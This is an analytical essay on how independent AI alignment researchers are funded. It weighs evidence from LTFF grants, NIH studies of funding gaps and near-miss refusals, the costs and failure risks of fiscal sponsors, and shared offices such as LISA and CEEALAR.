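Hobbhahn is the best-documented example of someone who received a small LTFF grant and went on to found an organisation. He received $30,103 in July 2022 for nine months of research. According to the ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a page by the managers who had approved the grant, he published several papers with leading researchers and went on to found Apollo Research, which then worked with the UK government's AI taskforce. Open Philanthropy gave Apollo $1,535,480 to get started and later another $2,178,700. Hobbhahn has since offered $1,000 to $20,000 on Manifund for projects such as two months of full-time independent research.

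This grantee wasn't strictly an independent researcher, because he did the work alongside a doctorate in Tübingen. If the grant had led nowhere, he would still have had a degree to finish, while someone who had quit a job to take the same $30,103 would have been in a much weaker position.

Jay Bailey went from his interpretability grant to a job with the UK government. The co-founder of Decode Research came from the MATS extension, whose members generally had to find their own grants. Of the three people described here, only the co-founder has a known comparison group. Of the 18 people MATS reached, one had started an organisation within about five months, and three had no paid work.

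The grant's contribution to any of these careers is very hard to determine. At least three programmes may have contributed to Apollo's founding. The LTFF paid Hobbhahn for nine months, an alumnus told MATS in its 2024 survey that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS", and both of Apollo's co-founders had attended AI Safety Camp. All three programmes could have been necessary, but a donor who added up their contributions would count the same organisation as three successes.

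The LTFF also chose Hobbhahn because he already looked likely to succeed. The managers noted his good record of publishing alignment research online and his place in a very selective German scholarship programme. Someone with that record might have found the money elsewhere, or done the same research more slowly in the evenings. Bailey's case has the same difficulty, because he was an experienced programmer when he applied. Sempere's finding that experienced grantees did better could mean that grants are most useful to experienced people, or that experienced people do well with or without a grant.

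Success stories are even weaker evidence of how common such careers are. The ARM Fund's *Grants*, which appears on a website that asks for donations, lists 12 grants that the fund's managers had recommended at the LTFF. The recipients include Hobbhahn; Arthur Conmy, who received $52,000 for six months of interpretability research with an experienced mentor; and Jessica Rumbelow, who received $195,000 to start Leap Laboratories. The list might look much the same whether 1% or 10% of the LTFF's 820 grants had led to a new organisation, since the managers could have picked their examples from about eight in the first case and about 80 in the second.

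Bergal's choices show that a fund's best grants can be very different from its typical one. When she stepped down as chair in 2023, she named seven public grantees that stood out as "great". Only one, Vanessa Kosoy, fits the description of an independent alignment researcher. The others include a prediction market, a podcast, a forecasting tournament and MATS.

The LTFF may have had the records to run a much better test by comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, as researchers have done in other sciences. The two groups should have been about equally promising, so a large difference between their later careers would probably be due to the money. The LTFF would have had far fewer applicants near the funding cutoff than those studies had, but even a rough comparison would have included people who were rejected and then disappeared from view.

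## What studies of other sciences show about funding gaps

Nobody is known to have made that comparison for alignment grants, or to have done any other causal study of them. The closest evidence comes from American biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a budget of about $40 billion a year and keeps records of its grants and applicants' scores. Its main research grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years and gives a scientist enough money to run a laboratory. That scientist, called the principal investigator, can apply to renew it. The grant also pays doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians, whose jobs may depend on its renewal.

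### When the renewal comes late

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied what happens to people paid from research grants when a renewal is late. They linked university records of whom each grant paid to US tax and earnings records. Unlike the fellowship surveys, they could therefore track people who had left research without needing them to respond.

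One study compared laboratories whose new money arrived more than 30 days after the old grant ended with laboratories whose money arrived within 30 days. All the laboratories eventually got their renewals, so the results show the effect of a delay, not a refusal.

Some people leave a laboratory at the end of a grant whatever happens, because they finish a doctorate or find a better job. To allow for this, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

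effect of the delay = (interrupted group after − before) − (uninterrupted group after − before)

The method removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one having more students. It assumes that without the delay both groups would have changed in the same way. This assumption could be wrong if the NIH renews its strongest projects first, since their staff may have had better prospects anyway.

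In laboratories with only one R01, a funding delay raised the probability that a member was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40 per cent. This implies a rise from about 7.5 per cent to 10.5 per cent.

"Not working in the United States" includes people who took a job abroad, so Tham and colleagues checked who appeared in the 2020 census. They concluded that about half of the extra people without American jobs had probably left the country for good. This group was also 90 per cent less likely to publish in a given year, so most of them don't seem to have continued their research elsewhere. The effects were larger for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

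Among people who kept working in the United States, those whose laboratories had a funding gap earned about 20 per cent less than those whose laboratories did not. Trainees and other non-faculty staff lost the most. The estimate leaves out everyone who stopped working or moved abroad, so the true loss is larger if those people would have been the lowest earners and smaller if they would have been the highest.

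Staudt, Cheng and colleagues (2024), presenting the same study at a conference, found that the delay raised non-employment about a third as much as motherhood does among women with doctorates in biology. They also estimated that delays accounted for 5 per cent of all non-employment among the research staff in their data. Most people in an interrupted laboratory stayed in work, but a rise of three in a hundred is large given that the NIH went on to renew the grant and the money was only late.

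### Why a second grant helped

The main results show no measurable harm to staff in laboratories with several R01s. But a supplementary estimate shows a dip in their earnings late in the follow-up, so a second grant may not have protected them completely.

*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used payment records from 31 universities to compare laboratories whose grants were renewed late with those renewed on time. The median laboratory paid four people if it had one grant and eight if it had several.

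| | One R01 | Several R01s |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals studied | 356, of which 72 were late | 693, of which 165 were late |
| Median monthly spending a year before expiry | $17,100 | $40,200 |
| Effect of a delay on total spending | 52% lower over 16 months | Roughly stable |
| Effect on number of people paid, month after expiry | 87% lower | 22% lower |

The figures, including the 87 per cent, cover only the laboratory's NIH grants, so they don't show how many people lost their jobs. Some may have moved to a teaching post or to university money. But a year after the old grant expired, postdoctoral researchers in interrupted laboratories with one R01 were still 13 percentage points less likely to receive pay from any grant. The gap was 6 points for doctoral students and 5 for research staff.

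A second grant kept people in their jobs because the investigator could use it to pay them while the first was late. Investigators who win several grants may also be better at finding money in a crisis, so the second grant may not fully explain why their staff kept their jobs. Still, the comparison is between interrupted and uninterrupted laboratories that both had several grants, so it shows more than that large laboratories are more secure.

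For an alignment researcher, this is an argument for holding two grants at once. A second funder to approach after a refusal gives much less protection, because the new application takes time. Suppose a researcher needs $5,500 a month and has two grants that each pay half, one ending in June and the other in September. If the first renewal is three months late, the researcher is short $8,250 over the summer. With a single grant ending in June, the same delay would leave a shortfall of $16,500. But a researcher with two grants has to satisfy two funders and write twice as many applications.

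The second grant in these studies also came from the NIH. Different end dates were enough to protect the laboratories from a delay to one grant, but would not protect them from a cut across the whole agency. In 2025 the NIH awarded 24 per cent fewer R01s, or 1,319 fewer than expected, according to *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), a report from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. An investigator whose two grants came up for renewal that year could have lost both. Alignment researchers whose funders share donors face the same risk.

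### When bridge funding has to arrive

Tham and colleagues also found that funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than gaps of 30 to 90 days.

The most likely explanation is that much of the damage happens early. A postdoctoral researcher who doesn't know in May whether there will be a salary in July starts looking for another job, and doesn't come back when the money arrives in October. It is also possible that long gaps did more harm but the study had too few of them to detect it. The result therefore supports preventing gaps more strongly than it supports the claim that a long gap is no worse than a short one.

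If the early explanation is right, funders need to promise bridge funding before the old grant ends. Three months of funding that arrives in the fourth month of a gap may help the researcher pay off debts, but they may already have taken another job. JJ Hepburn's experience at AI Safety Support fits this. By the time he learned why the LTFF's decision was late, he no longer wanted to run the organisation.

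Universities can lend laboratories money during a gap, but it doesn't always go to salaries. An administrator told Tham that it was easier to get internal money for essentials such as live animals than for salaries. Investigators short of money might be advised to shrink their laboratories. Doctoral students could find a new supervisor or teach, while postdoctoral researchers would have to find a new job. This is one administrator's account, but it helps explain how staff at rich universities could suffer from a delay of a few weeks.

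Early renewal decisions can partly replace bridge funding. The NIH lets investigators spend money up to 90 days before a new grant begins, and Tham thinks this is probably why spending in the two groups began to differ about three months before the old grants expired. Investigators who knew their renewal was coming could keep hiring, while the others had to wait. An alignment fund could help its grantees in the same way by deciding on renewals three months before a grant ends, though this suits a twelve-month grant better than a six-month one.

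Funders also have some control over how many gaps occur. In the 1996 fiscal year, two government shutdowns disrupted grant reviews across the NIH. More than 40 per cent of R01 renewals came over 30 days late at one NIH institute, the National Cancer Institute, compared with just over 10 per cent at another, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Tham suggests that funders sometimes hold money back because their budget is uncertain or because a better project might arrive later in the year. The LTFF's managers did something similar when they put applications on hold in 2023. Tham argues that the harm from such delays can outweigh the benefit of funding better projects.

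None of these researchers tested bridge funding directly. A direct test would require a funder to offer it to some laboratories and not others, or a rule with the same effect. Staudt and colleagues ended their presentation by asking whether universities could use bridge funding to insure more of their staff.

An alignment fund might face only a modest cost if it advanced two months' money to everyone who applied for renewal on time. If it deducts the advance from the next grant, it pays extra only for the people it refuses, who get two months to look for work. The median six-month grant is $33,000, or $5,500 a month, so each advance would be $11,000. With a renewal rate of 80 per cent, the average cost is 0.2 × $11,000 = $2,200 per applicant, or about 7 per cent of a grant. With a renewal rate of 50 per cent, it would be $5,500 per applicant, which is harder to justify to donors.

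### Longer grants that tolerate failure

The R01 studies show what happens when money stops for a while, but not whether researchers would do better work if they had longer to do it. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) comes closer to answering that question. It examines biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation that chooses people and lets them decide what to work on. The investigators received support for five years at a time, and their first review was lenient. Anyone who failed a review still got about two years of declining support, which served as bridge funding.

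The study compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH grants. Because the two groups differed, the researchers gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI investigators before their appointment, then compared how each group's output changed.

The HHMI investigators published about 40 per cent more papers than expected from the comparison group, and nearly twice as many in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also explored more new topics. As one would expect from people taking more risks, they had more failures too, meaning papers cited less than anything they had published before their appointment.

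Nintil, a blog about science and technology, calls the effect huge and perhaps too good to be true. It also argues that the model may not work on a large scale, because HHMI supports a small elite. HHMI chose these scientists after interviewing them and reading their plans, and may have seen promise that didn't show in their earlier publications, which the weighting can't correct for. HHMI investigators also received more money and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from having more time.

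This comparison is even further from a choice between six and twelve months, since an R01, the less secure arrangement in the study, lasts eight to ten times as long as a typical solo grant. HHMI and the NIH differ mostly in how they treat a scientist whose first idea has failed, and the LTFF's higher bar for renewals is closer to the NIH's approach. The study gives some support to Dan Braun's suspicion that funding pushes alignment researchers towards modest projects. It offers little evidence on whether a beginner with no record would use five years well.

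### What one refusal does to a career

A delay is less serious than a refusal, but the effects of refusal are harder to measure because funders try to refuse the weaker applicants. If those applicants later do badly, the refusal may not be the cause. Studies can avoid this problem by comparing applicants who narrowly missed funding with those who narrowly won it, because reviewers' scores are too imprecise to show which applicants so close to the funding line are stronger.

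*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared scientists who applied for NIH R01 grants early in their careers, between 1990 and 2005. Of these, 623 scored just below the funding line and 561 scored just above it. A near miss predicted a more than 10 per cent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. Some of these people may have gone to industry or found other funders rather than left science.

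The near-miss applicants who stayed published about as many papers over the next ten years as the narrow winners, and a larger share of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, about 16 per cent of the near-miss applicants' papers were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year, compared with about 13 per cent for the narrow winners.

Researchers who persist after a refusal are a selected group, so their results do not show that refusal is good for researchers in general. Suppose there are two groups of 100 scientists. In each, 90 will go on to write two important papers and 10 will write none, so both groups average 1.8. If a refusal drives the 10 out of one group, the average among those who remain rises 11 per cent to 2.0, although nobody has become a better scientist.

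Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the weakest performers from the winning group until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group still performed better. They concluded that the setback itself seemed to improve the work of those who persevered. Northwestern University's *Science proves that what doesn’t kill you makes you stronger* (2019) contrasts this finding with the idea that success in science breeds success.

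The correction makes it less likely that selection explains the whole difference, but it doesn't account for the people who left, whose later work is mostly unknown. For judging how precarious a career is, the one in ten who left matter at least as much as the average citation count of the other nine. A fund that looked only at the applicants who stayed could easily come to believe that its refusals did no harm.

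In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared R01 applicants of all ages on either side of the funding line, using applications from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They thought the effect was small partly because scientists who missed out often found money elsewhere.

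The two results can be reconciled, because a small average loss can be consistent with a very large loss for a few people. If one person in ten leaves and stops publishing, while the other nine publish as much as before, the group's output falls by 10 per cent. That is not far from the 7 per cent that Jacob and Lefgren found. The match is rough, since the samples differ and some leavers surely kept publishing.

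Jacob and Lefgren also studied NIH fellowships for postdoctoral researchers, which resemble solo grants more closely because they mainly pay for one person's time. Winning a fellowship also led to about one extra publication in five years, but this was a 20 per cent increase because postdoctoral researchers publish less to begin with. Even these applicants usually had a supervisor and a laboratory that might keep them on after a refusal.

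### Would a solo alignment researcher fare better or worse?

The R01 figures can't be applied directly to independent alignment researchers. Some differences between the two groups suggest that funding gaps would have larger effects on alignment researchers, and others suggest smaller ones. Whether a gap leaves a researcher without work is also a separate question from whether it ends their alignment research.

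A university may support its laboratory staff by offering a doctoral student some teaching or lending the investigator money. A solo researcher has neither option, which makes both outcomes more likely. But universities seem reluctant to cover salaries, which narrows the difference. Postdoctoral researchers got the least help of this kind and had the largest lasting drop in grant-funded pay, so they are probably a better guide to solo researchers than the average for all staff.

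Solo researchers also have no principal investigator to keep them on with money from another grant, so a gap harms them more unless they have arranged overlapping grants of their own. But they know exactly when their money ends and can speak to the funder themselves, while a technician may learn of a problem only when the investigator mentions it. This should reduce the harm from surprise, though it helps less if the fund doesn't answer emails, as some LTFF applicants complained in 2023.

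Industry skills have the largest effect. Many alignment researchers can work as software or machine learning engineers, so they are less likely than biologists to be unemployed after a gap and may not lose any income, but having that option also makes a gap more likely to end their research. If a stipend is 70 per cent of an industry salary, as under the LTFF's rule, returning to industry raises pay by 43 per cent. Someone who studied alignment grantees only through tax records could conclude that losing a grant was good for them, and miss that they had stopped working on alignment. Researchers in pure mathematics or philosophy have fewer well-paid alternatives, so their outcomes should be more like those of the R01 staff.

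Funding gaps probably have less effect on moves abroad among independent alignment researchers than among trainees in American laboratories. Many of those trainees come from other countries, and their right to stay may depend on their job. A solo grant doesn't usually provide a visa, so most grantees already live somewhere they can legally stay without a grant, and a gap doesn't force them to leave.

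A funding gap may do less damage to the research itself. A laboratory that can't pay its staff may lose a team that took years to build. Tham found no clear effect of funding interruptions on publications, and suggested that scientists might use the time to think and write, which needs little money. A theorist working alone can do the same for a month or two if they have savings, but someone running experiments on rented computers may have to stop at once.

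Solo researchers also come up for renewal far more often, ten times in five years on six-month grants compared with once on a five-year grant. A little over 20 per cent of the R01 renewals in Tham's data were more than 30 days late. If each six-month renewal had the same 20 per cent chance of a long delay, and the delays were independent, the probability of at least one in five years would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. R01 holders can also apply one or two years before their money runs out, which is impossible on a six-month grant. Even if each gap did less harm than in biology, the total harm over five years could easily be greater.

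People who accept six-month grants know that a funding gap may follow, and those with savings or a working partner are more likely to apply. Each gap should therefore do less harm, on average, to actual grantees than it would to everyone able to do the work.

Everyone in the interruption study got their renewal, but many alignment researchers don't. The near-miss studies are a better guide for those who are refused, though an exit rate of 10 per cent is probably too low an estimate for them. The R01 applicants were mostly scientists with university posts, who could apply again the next year while still drawing a salary, whereas a solo researcher has to pay for that year some other way.

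## Whether fiscal sponsorship helps

A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers grants for a person or project without charitable status. It doesn't normally provide its own money, so it can't support a researcher in the months after a grant application is refused. But it can give researchers access to donors who fund only charities, and some sponsors employ the researcher, which provides protections that a grantee would otherwise have to buy. In return, the charity takes a fee and controls the money.

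### Two forms of sponsorship

In both forms, the researcher finds a donor, who gives the money to the sponsor. The sponsor takes its fee and makes sure the rest pays for charitable work. The later steps depend on the agreement. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes the two most common American models.

Under full sponsorship, known as Model A, the project becomes part of the charity. The charity employs the researcher, owns the money and is liable for what the project does. Its fee is generally 10 to 15 per cent of donations. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* notes that this is an internal charge, because the charity is moving money between its own funds.

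Under Model C, the regranting form, the sponsor accepts the donation and then makes a grant to a separate recipient, who runs the work and handles their own taxes and legal affairs. Fees are lower, at 4 to 9 per cent. Some of these sponsors reimburse expenses instead of paying in advance, which suits stipends poorly because few researchers can pay six months' rent before being reimbursed.

Only full sponsorship makes the charity an employer, so only this form can provide a payroll, a staff insurance plan or a work visa. Not every sponsor offers all three, and a researcher who needs a visa should ask before signing.

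Employment also gives the sponsor final control over the project. The law school gives the example of a community garden, whose direction the sponsor's board can change if the sponsor dislikes it. A board could change a research agenda in the same way, which matters to people who chose independent work so that they could set their own.

### Why charities find individuals harder to pay

An American charity that lets its money go to non-charitable purposes can lose its tax exemption. When it gives to another registered charity, the recipient has its own board, accounts and legal duty to spend the money properly. An individual usually has none of these, so the donor has to define the charitable purpose, draw up an agreement and check how the money was spent. This takes about as much work for $30,000 as for $3 million.

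The LTFF's managers dealt with this through CEA, their host charity. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote that he had gradually begun to adjust what he would consider to what CEA could handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but didn't want to keep working that way. An applicant could thus lose out for reasons unrelated to the research. EA Funds and CEA are working on smoother procedures for the Transformative AI Fund.

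Other donors avoid the problem by paying only public charities. These donors are most often private foundations and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders recommend where the money goes), according to the *FAQs* of Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor that specialises in AI safety. If a researcher has a sponsor, such a donor makes an ordinary gift to that charity, which takes on the checking.

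Sometimes the funder arranges fiscal sponsorship itself. For its 2023 Lightspeed Grants, Lightcone Infrastructure used Hack Club Bank as the fiscal sponsor for anyone who needed one. Lightcone Commons does something similar, and normally charges a 3 per cent platform fee on top of the evaluators' share. A researcher who applies there has little reason to find a separate sponsor just to receive the money.

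### What is left of $60,000

Ashgro charges 5 to 10 per cent of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size and complexity. On a $60,000 grant, that is $3,000 to $6,000. To keep $60,000 after a 10 per cent fee, the researcher would have to raise $66,667.

Employment by a sponsor doesn't remove the payroll taxes that self-employed people pay, because the sponsor has no other money for the project and takes the employer's half out of the same grant. The table compares an American who receives $60,000 directly, and owes self-employment tax on all of it, with an American employed by a sponsor. It leaves out income tax, insurance and research costs, and rounds to the nearest $100.

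| | Paid directly | Employed, 5% fee | Employed, 10% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Sponsor's fee | None | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Social Security and Medicare taxes, both halves | $8,500 | $8,100 | $7,700 |
| Left before income tax | $51,500 | $48,900 | $46,300 |

The researcher is $2,600 to $5,200 worse off with the sponsor. A health plan would reduce the salary further, since the employer's share of the premium also comes out of the grant. However, a staff plan may be better value than one the researcher could buy alone.

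In return, Ashgro handles the accounting, legal work and tax compliance, and gives project leads a website where they can see how much money is left. If the $60,000 covers six months of full-time work, the researcher's time costs about $58 an hour, so Ashgro has to save the researcher 104 hours, or four hours a week, to justify a $6,000 fee. That seems unlikely for someone working alone with one grant and few expenses. At $3,000, the sponsor has to save two hours a week, which is more plausible for someone who pays collaborators or rents computers.

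If a donor can't pay individuals, a researcher who uses a sponsor charging 10 per cent gets $54,000 of a $60,000 grant instead of nothing. A researcher who puts all their grants through the sponsor needs a better chance of funding to come out ahead. A 50 per cent chance of a $60,000 grant is worth $30,000 on average. With $54,000 left after the fee, the chance has to rise to just under 56 per cent to give the same average. Having one more donor seriously consider the application could raise it by that much.

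Outside the United States, a sponsored researcher can lose more to tax than to the sponsor's fee. Ashgro works with projects in most countries but warns that staff owe normal income tax on their salaries. In a country that exempts some research grants from tax, such as Brazil, a researcher who accepts a sponsor could owe tax on money that would otherwise have been exempt.

### Sponsors open to alignment researchers

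The *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, listed seven fiscal sponsors in March. Ashgro is the clearest fit for someone working alone. One of its examples of a strong candidate is an independent technical researcher who has received a grant, and it offers full sponsorship, with the project lead as an employee. Its FAQs set no minimum size.

Convergence Analysis, a research charity, sponsors outside teams. Its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* sets a fee of about 7 per cent of spending and a minimum spend of $100,000 a year. Convergence promises an answer within two weeks of an introductory call. A researcher who spends $60,000 in six months is on pace to meet the minimum, but will reach it only if another grant follows. Convergence also asks for strong funding prospects, which many grantees lack.

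Minimums like this make sense for the sponsor. A sponsor that takes 7 per cent of $100,000 gets $7,000 a year to cover contracts, payroll, bookkeeping and tax filings. One that takes 5 per cent of a single $60,000 grant gets $3,000 for much of the same work.

The other sponsors on the list vary in how well they suit one person:

- The AI Alignment Foundation offers both grants and sponsorship to independent researchers, and *Funding* (2026), a companion directory, showed it accepting applications all year. AE Studio, a technology company, founded it to support neglected research directions, according to the AI Alignment Foundation's *Current openings*.
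- Beacon is a new sponsor that offers researchers administrative support and protection from bureaucracy.
- Rethink Priorities, a research charity, accepts projects led by individuals, but usually works on a much larger scale. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking new impactful projects to support* reports seven projects in 2024 with expected spending of $6.45 million, or about $920,000 each.
- SparkWell gives nonprofit projects a temporary home while they test their ideas and prepare to become independent organisations.
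- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative mainly helps university research groups. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes its services to them as free, but a researcher without a university is an awkward fit.
- Players Philanthropy Fund is a generalist with more than 600 projects. It advertises an "industry-low fee" in Players Philanthropy Fund's *Benefits & Services of Fiscal Sponsorship*.

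Fiscal sponsorship can be hard to get. Impala's profile *Rethink Priorities* reports 71 expressions of interest in sponsorship since July 2022 and 12 supported projects, some of which the charity may have started itself. At most about one in six enquiries led to support, though some enquirers may have withdrawn.

### What a sponsor changes for the researcher

Fiscal sponsorship does not make a researcher's income last longer. Convergence leaves fundraising to the people it sponsors, and an employment contract with a sponsor is only as secure as the project's funding. A researcher on a six-month grant becomes an employee whose salary is funded for six months, and still has to apply for renewal.

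A fiscal sponsor can give a researcher access to more funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, aims to support organisations. Its 2025 recommendations include projects that Ashgro sponsors, so a project without its own charity can win this kind of money. It is less clear that a lone researcher can. A sponsor removes the legal obstacle, but an evaluator who prefers to fund teams may still turn down a single person. The sponsor also holds the money from every donor, so a researcher could lose access to two independent grants if the sponsor fails.

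Full sponsorship may make a funding gap slightly easier to get through if it qualifies the researcher for unemployment insurance. Eligibility depends on the state, the employer and how long the researcher worked there. Sponsorship provides no other money between grants unless the sponsor has reserves and is willing to lend them.

Full sponsorship should help most with benefits, but the evidence is uneven. Impala's profile lists 20 visa applications in Britain and the United States for projects at Rethink Priorities, and 71 staff it onboarded. It doesn't give the number of visas granted or show that any went to a solo researcher. Ashgro lists HR among its services, but its FAQs don't mention health insurance or visas.

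When the grant ends, a sponsored researcher has worked for a registered charity, which may look better on a CV than a year of self-employment. The law school suggests that a sponsor's name also builds trust with donors. Nobody seems to have tested this for alignment researchers, and many of their funders already know the applicants personally.

Most of the stronger claims for sponsorship come from sponsors and the clients they choose to quote. Apollo Research's chief operating officer told Rethink Priorities that sponsorship let the organisation launch far more quickly than it could have alone. The head of Consultants for Impact, another client, credited nearly 90 per cent of a year's impact to having her time free for core work and being able to expand the team. Ashgro's home page, *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, quotes the coordinator of AI Safety Info, who says Ashgro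 made the project possible by shielding the team from bureaucracy and helping it pay people around the world. There is no reason to doubt these accounts, but all three people ran organisations with staff to hire and pay, so they had much more administration to hand over than a person with one salary and no employees.

### When the sponsor is the risk

The Open Collective Foundation sponsored more than 600 groups when its board decided to dissolve it. Strode explained in *Open Collective Foundation Dissolving Effective 12/31/2024* (2024) that the foundation had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems to cope, and couldn't afford to fix this. He announced the closure on 28 February. An email from Strode gave groups until 15 March to accept donations, until 30 June to have employees, and until 30 September to spend or transfer their money.

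A researcher expecting a grant in April would have had only 16 days before the first deadline to find another sponsor or persuade the donor to pay earlier. Someone on the payroll had four months, a long time by the standards of short grants, but would have lost the job in June even with enough money to continue until December.

*An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) reported that by October some groups had set up their own charities or moved to new sponsors and many had stopped operating, but it gave no numbers. A low fee is of little use to a group if the sponsor can't cover its costs. One user replied to the original announcement that his organisation would have been eager to join even at a 20 per cent fee, and he hoped that a successor would charge enough to survive.

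Effective Ventures was much closer to alignment research. It was the legal home of CEA, EA Funds, around ten other projects and three individuals doing independent research. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson (2024), the chief executive of its American charity, describes what went wrong. The organisation had grown faster than its legal and financial staff. In 2022 some of its projects spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid, which in effect used up funds that belonged to the whole charity.

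After FTX collapsed, the two Effective Ventures charities paid its bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* says that this money was either FTX's own or came from donors who knew about and supported its use for the settlement. Other donors' gifts to the sponsored projects were therefore safe. But for several weeks, staff on every project needed central approval for any public statement about FTX, because a careless remark by one could expose all of them to legal claims.

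Robinson gives these shared risks as one reason for closing Effective Ventures, and says that most of the projects wanted to leave. He still thinks fiscal sponsors are useful, and other organisations kept asking to join during the crisis. The boards decided in 2023 to make every project independent. Giving What We Can left in August 2024, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has also left. CEA was still part of Effective Ventures when it published *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). Effective Ventures UK (2025) takes on no new projects and expects to wind down in 2026 or later.

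Large projects had years to leave their sponsors, and staff to handle the move. Setting up independently is much less practical for one researcher, who would have to found a charity, recruit a board and file its accounts to keep receiving the same salary. Moving to another sponsor or taking a job would be easier.

Both of these closures were orderly, but others were not. In Philadelphia, groups sponsored by the Federation of Neighborhood Centers couldn't access their own money in 2025. They reported unpaid invoices and payroll problems, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes one leader who had to hold emergency fundraisers while the sponsor kept what she had already raised. The sponsorship programme closed that December. WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’* puts the loss at more than $400,000 and reports that one group, a career development programme, had to shut. A consultancy later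 recommended a relief fund to repay groups in proportion to their losses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the fund would depend on new donations.

Being employed by a sponsor offers little protection if the sponsor stops paying, because the benefits that make full sponsorship attractive can stop too. An arts initiative in Oakland accused its sponsor of misappropriating its budget, and told KQED that its staff had gone without pay since August and without health insurance since September.

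These cases reached the news because they went badly, so they can't show how often sponsors fail, but they do show what to check. Paul Vandeventer, who ran a sponsor in Los Angeles, told LAist after an earlier collapse that a sponsor should keep each project's money in a restricted account and never use it for its own running costs. Audits can also give some warning. Fusion Partnerships, a Baltimore sponsor that announced the end of its services in 2025, had received a critical audit in 2022, according to CharityWatch's *Nonprofit Fiscal Sponsor Ends Services to Grassroots Charities* (2025).

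A researcher can also limit the loss by asking the donor to pay in instalments. Suppose $54,000 is left after the fee and the researcher spends $9,000 a month. If the donor pays everything in advance and the sponsor fails after two months, $36,000 is at risk. If half the grant is instead due after the third month, only $9,000 is at risk, and the donor can send the second half elsewhere. The donor must be willing to make two payments, however, and a late second payment would leave a gap in funding.

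## Whether shared offices help

Several grantees found working alone harder than being short of money. A fiscal sponsor can take over a researcher's paperwork, but the researcher still works alone. In a shared office, researchers sit among people who understand their work.

A shared office can help simply by letting researchers talk in person. Joseph Miller, an engineer at the research organisation FAR.AI, visited the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) while preparing to build on a paper by Arthur Conmy. He wrote in LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* that he could ask Conmy questions directly. Someone who has discussed a project over lunch can also vouch for it later to a funder or employer.

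Fox, Brozowski and colleagues write in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that residents get a desk at any hour, lunch and dinner, talks by well-known researchers, and help with immigration and accommodation. Working there may also help with grant applications, since a funder who has never heard of an applicant may know the office.

None of this support is income, so a member whose grant runs out keeps their desk but still has to pay rent at home. LISA did hope to pay ten research fellows about $100,000 a year each, but its fundraising proposal included them only in the most expensive of three budgets, which totaled $3.74 million a year.

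Cheap housing comes closest to replacing income because it makes savings last longer. CEEALAR, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research, runs a residence in Blackpool, England. CEEALAR says residents pay between nothing and £900 a month for a room, food and a place to work. Someone who spends $5,500 a month, the rate of the median six-month grant, gets through $11,000 of savings in two months. At CEEALAR's top price of about $1,200 a month, plus $400 for other expenses, the same savings last almost seven months. This only works for people who can stop paying rent elsewhere.

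### Four places to work

Lightcone Infrastructure, Oliver Habryka's organisation, ran the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley until 2023. LISA and CEEALAR are still running, and Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies, planned two hubs for early 2026.

| | Lightcone Offices, Berkeley | LISA, London | CEEALAR, Blackpool | Foresight hubs, San Francisco and Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
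| Opened | August 2021 | September 2023 | 2018 | 2026 |
| Capacity | 100 or more regular users | 120 planned | 15–20 residents | Unknown |
| Running cost per person per year | About $14,000 | About $10,000 planned, or $19,000 with subsidised desks | About £13,500, with housing and food | Unknown |
| Price to the user | Free | Depends on circumstances; some short visits free | £0–900 a month | Free |
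| Main test for admission | Respected work or good standing in the field | Research record or strong reference | A clear project; no credentials needed | Fit with the hub's topics and willingness to attend |
| Open to people without an employer in late 2026? | Closed | Yes, at least as visitors | Yes | Yes |

*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* reports monthly costs of $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink and $5,000 for contractors, plus about $75,000 a year of Lightcone staff time. Dividing the yearly total by 100 regular users gives an estimate of about $14,000 each. Between 500 and 600 people used the offices at some point, so the cost per visitor was far lower. Lightcone thought it had paid about one and a half times the rent it needed to, because it had started in a rented WeWork space and wanted to be able to leave at short notice.

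CEEALAR's figure is its £270,000 budget for 2026 divided among 20 residents. The cost was lower in late 2023, when CEEALAR put it at £625 per resident a month, or £7,500 a year.

At the median six-month stipend rate, a researcher costs $66,000 a year, so a $10,000 desk adds 15 per cent. If the funder could instead support more researchers who are just as good, the desk is worth buying only if it makes its user at least 15 per cent more productive. At Lightcone's cost, the required gain is 21 per cent. That gain seems achievable for someone like James Lucassen, whose work had nearly stopped when he was alone, but less likely for someone who already has good collaborators online.

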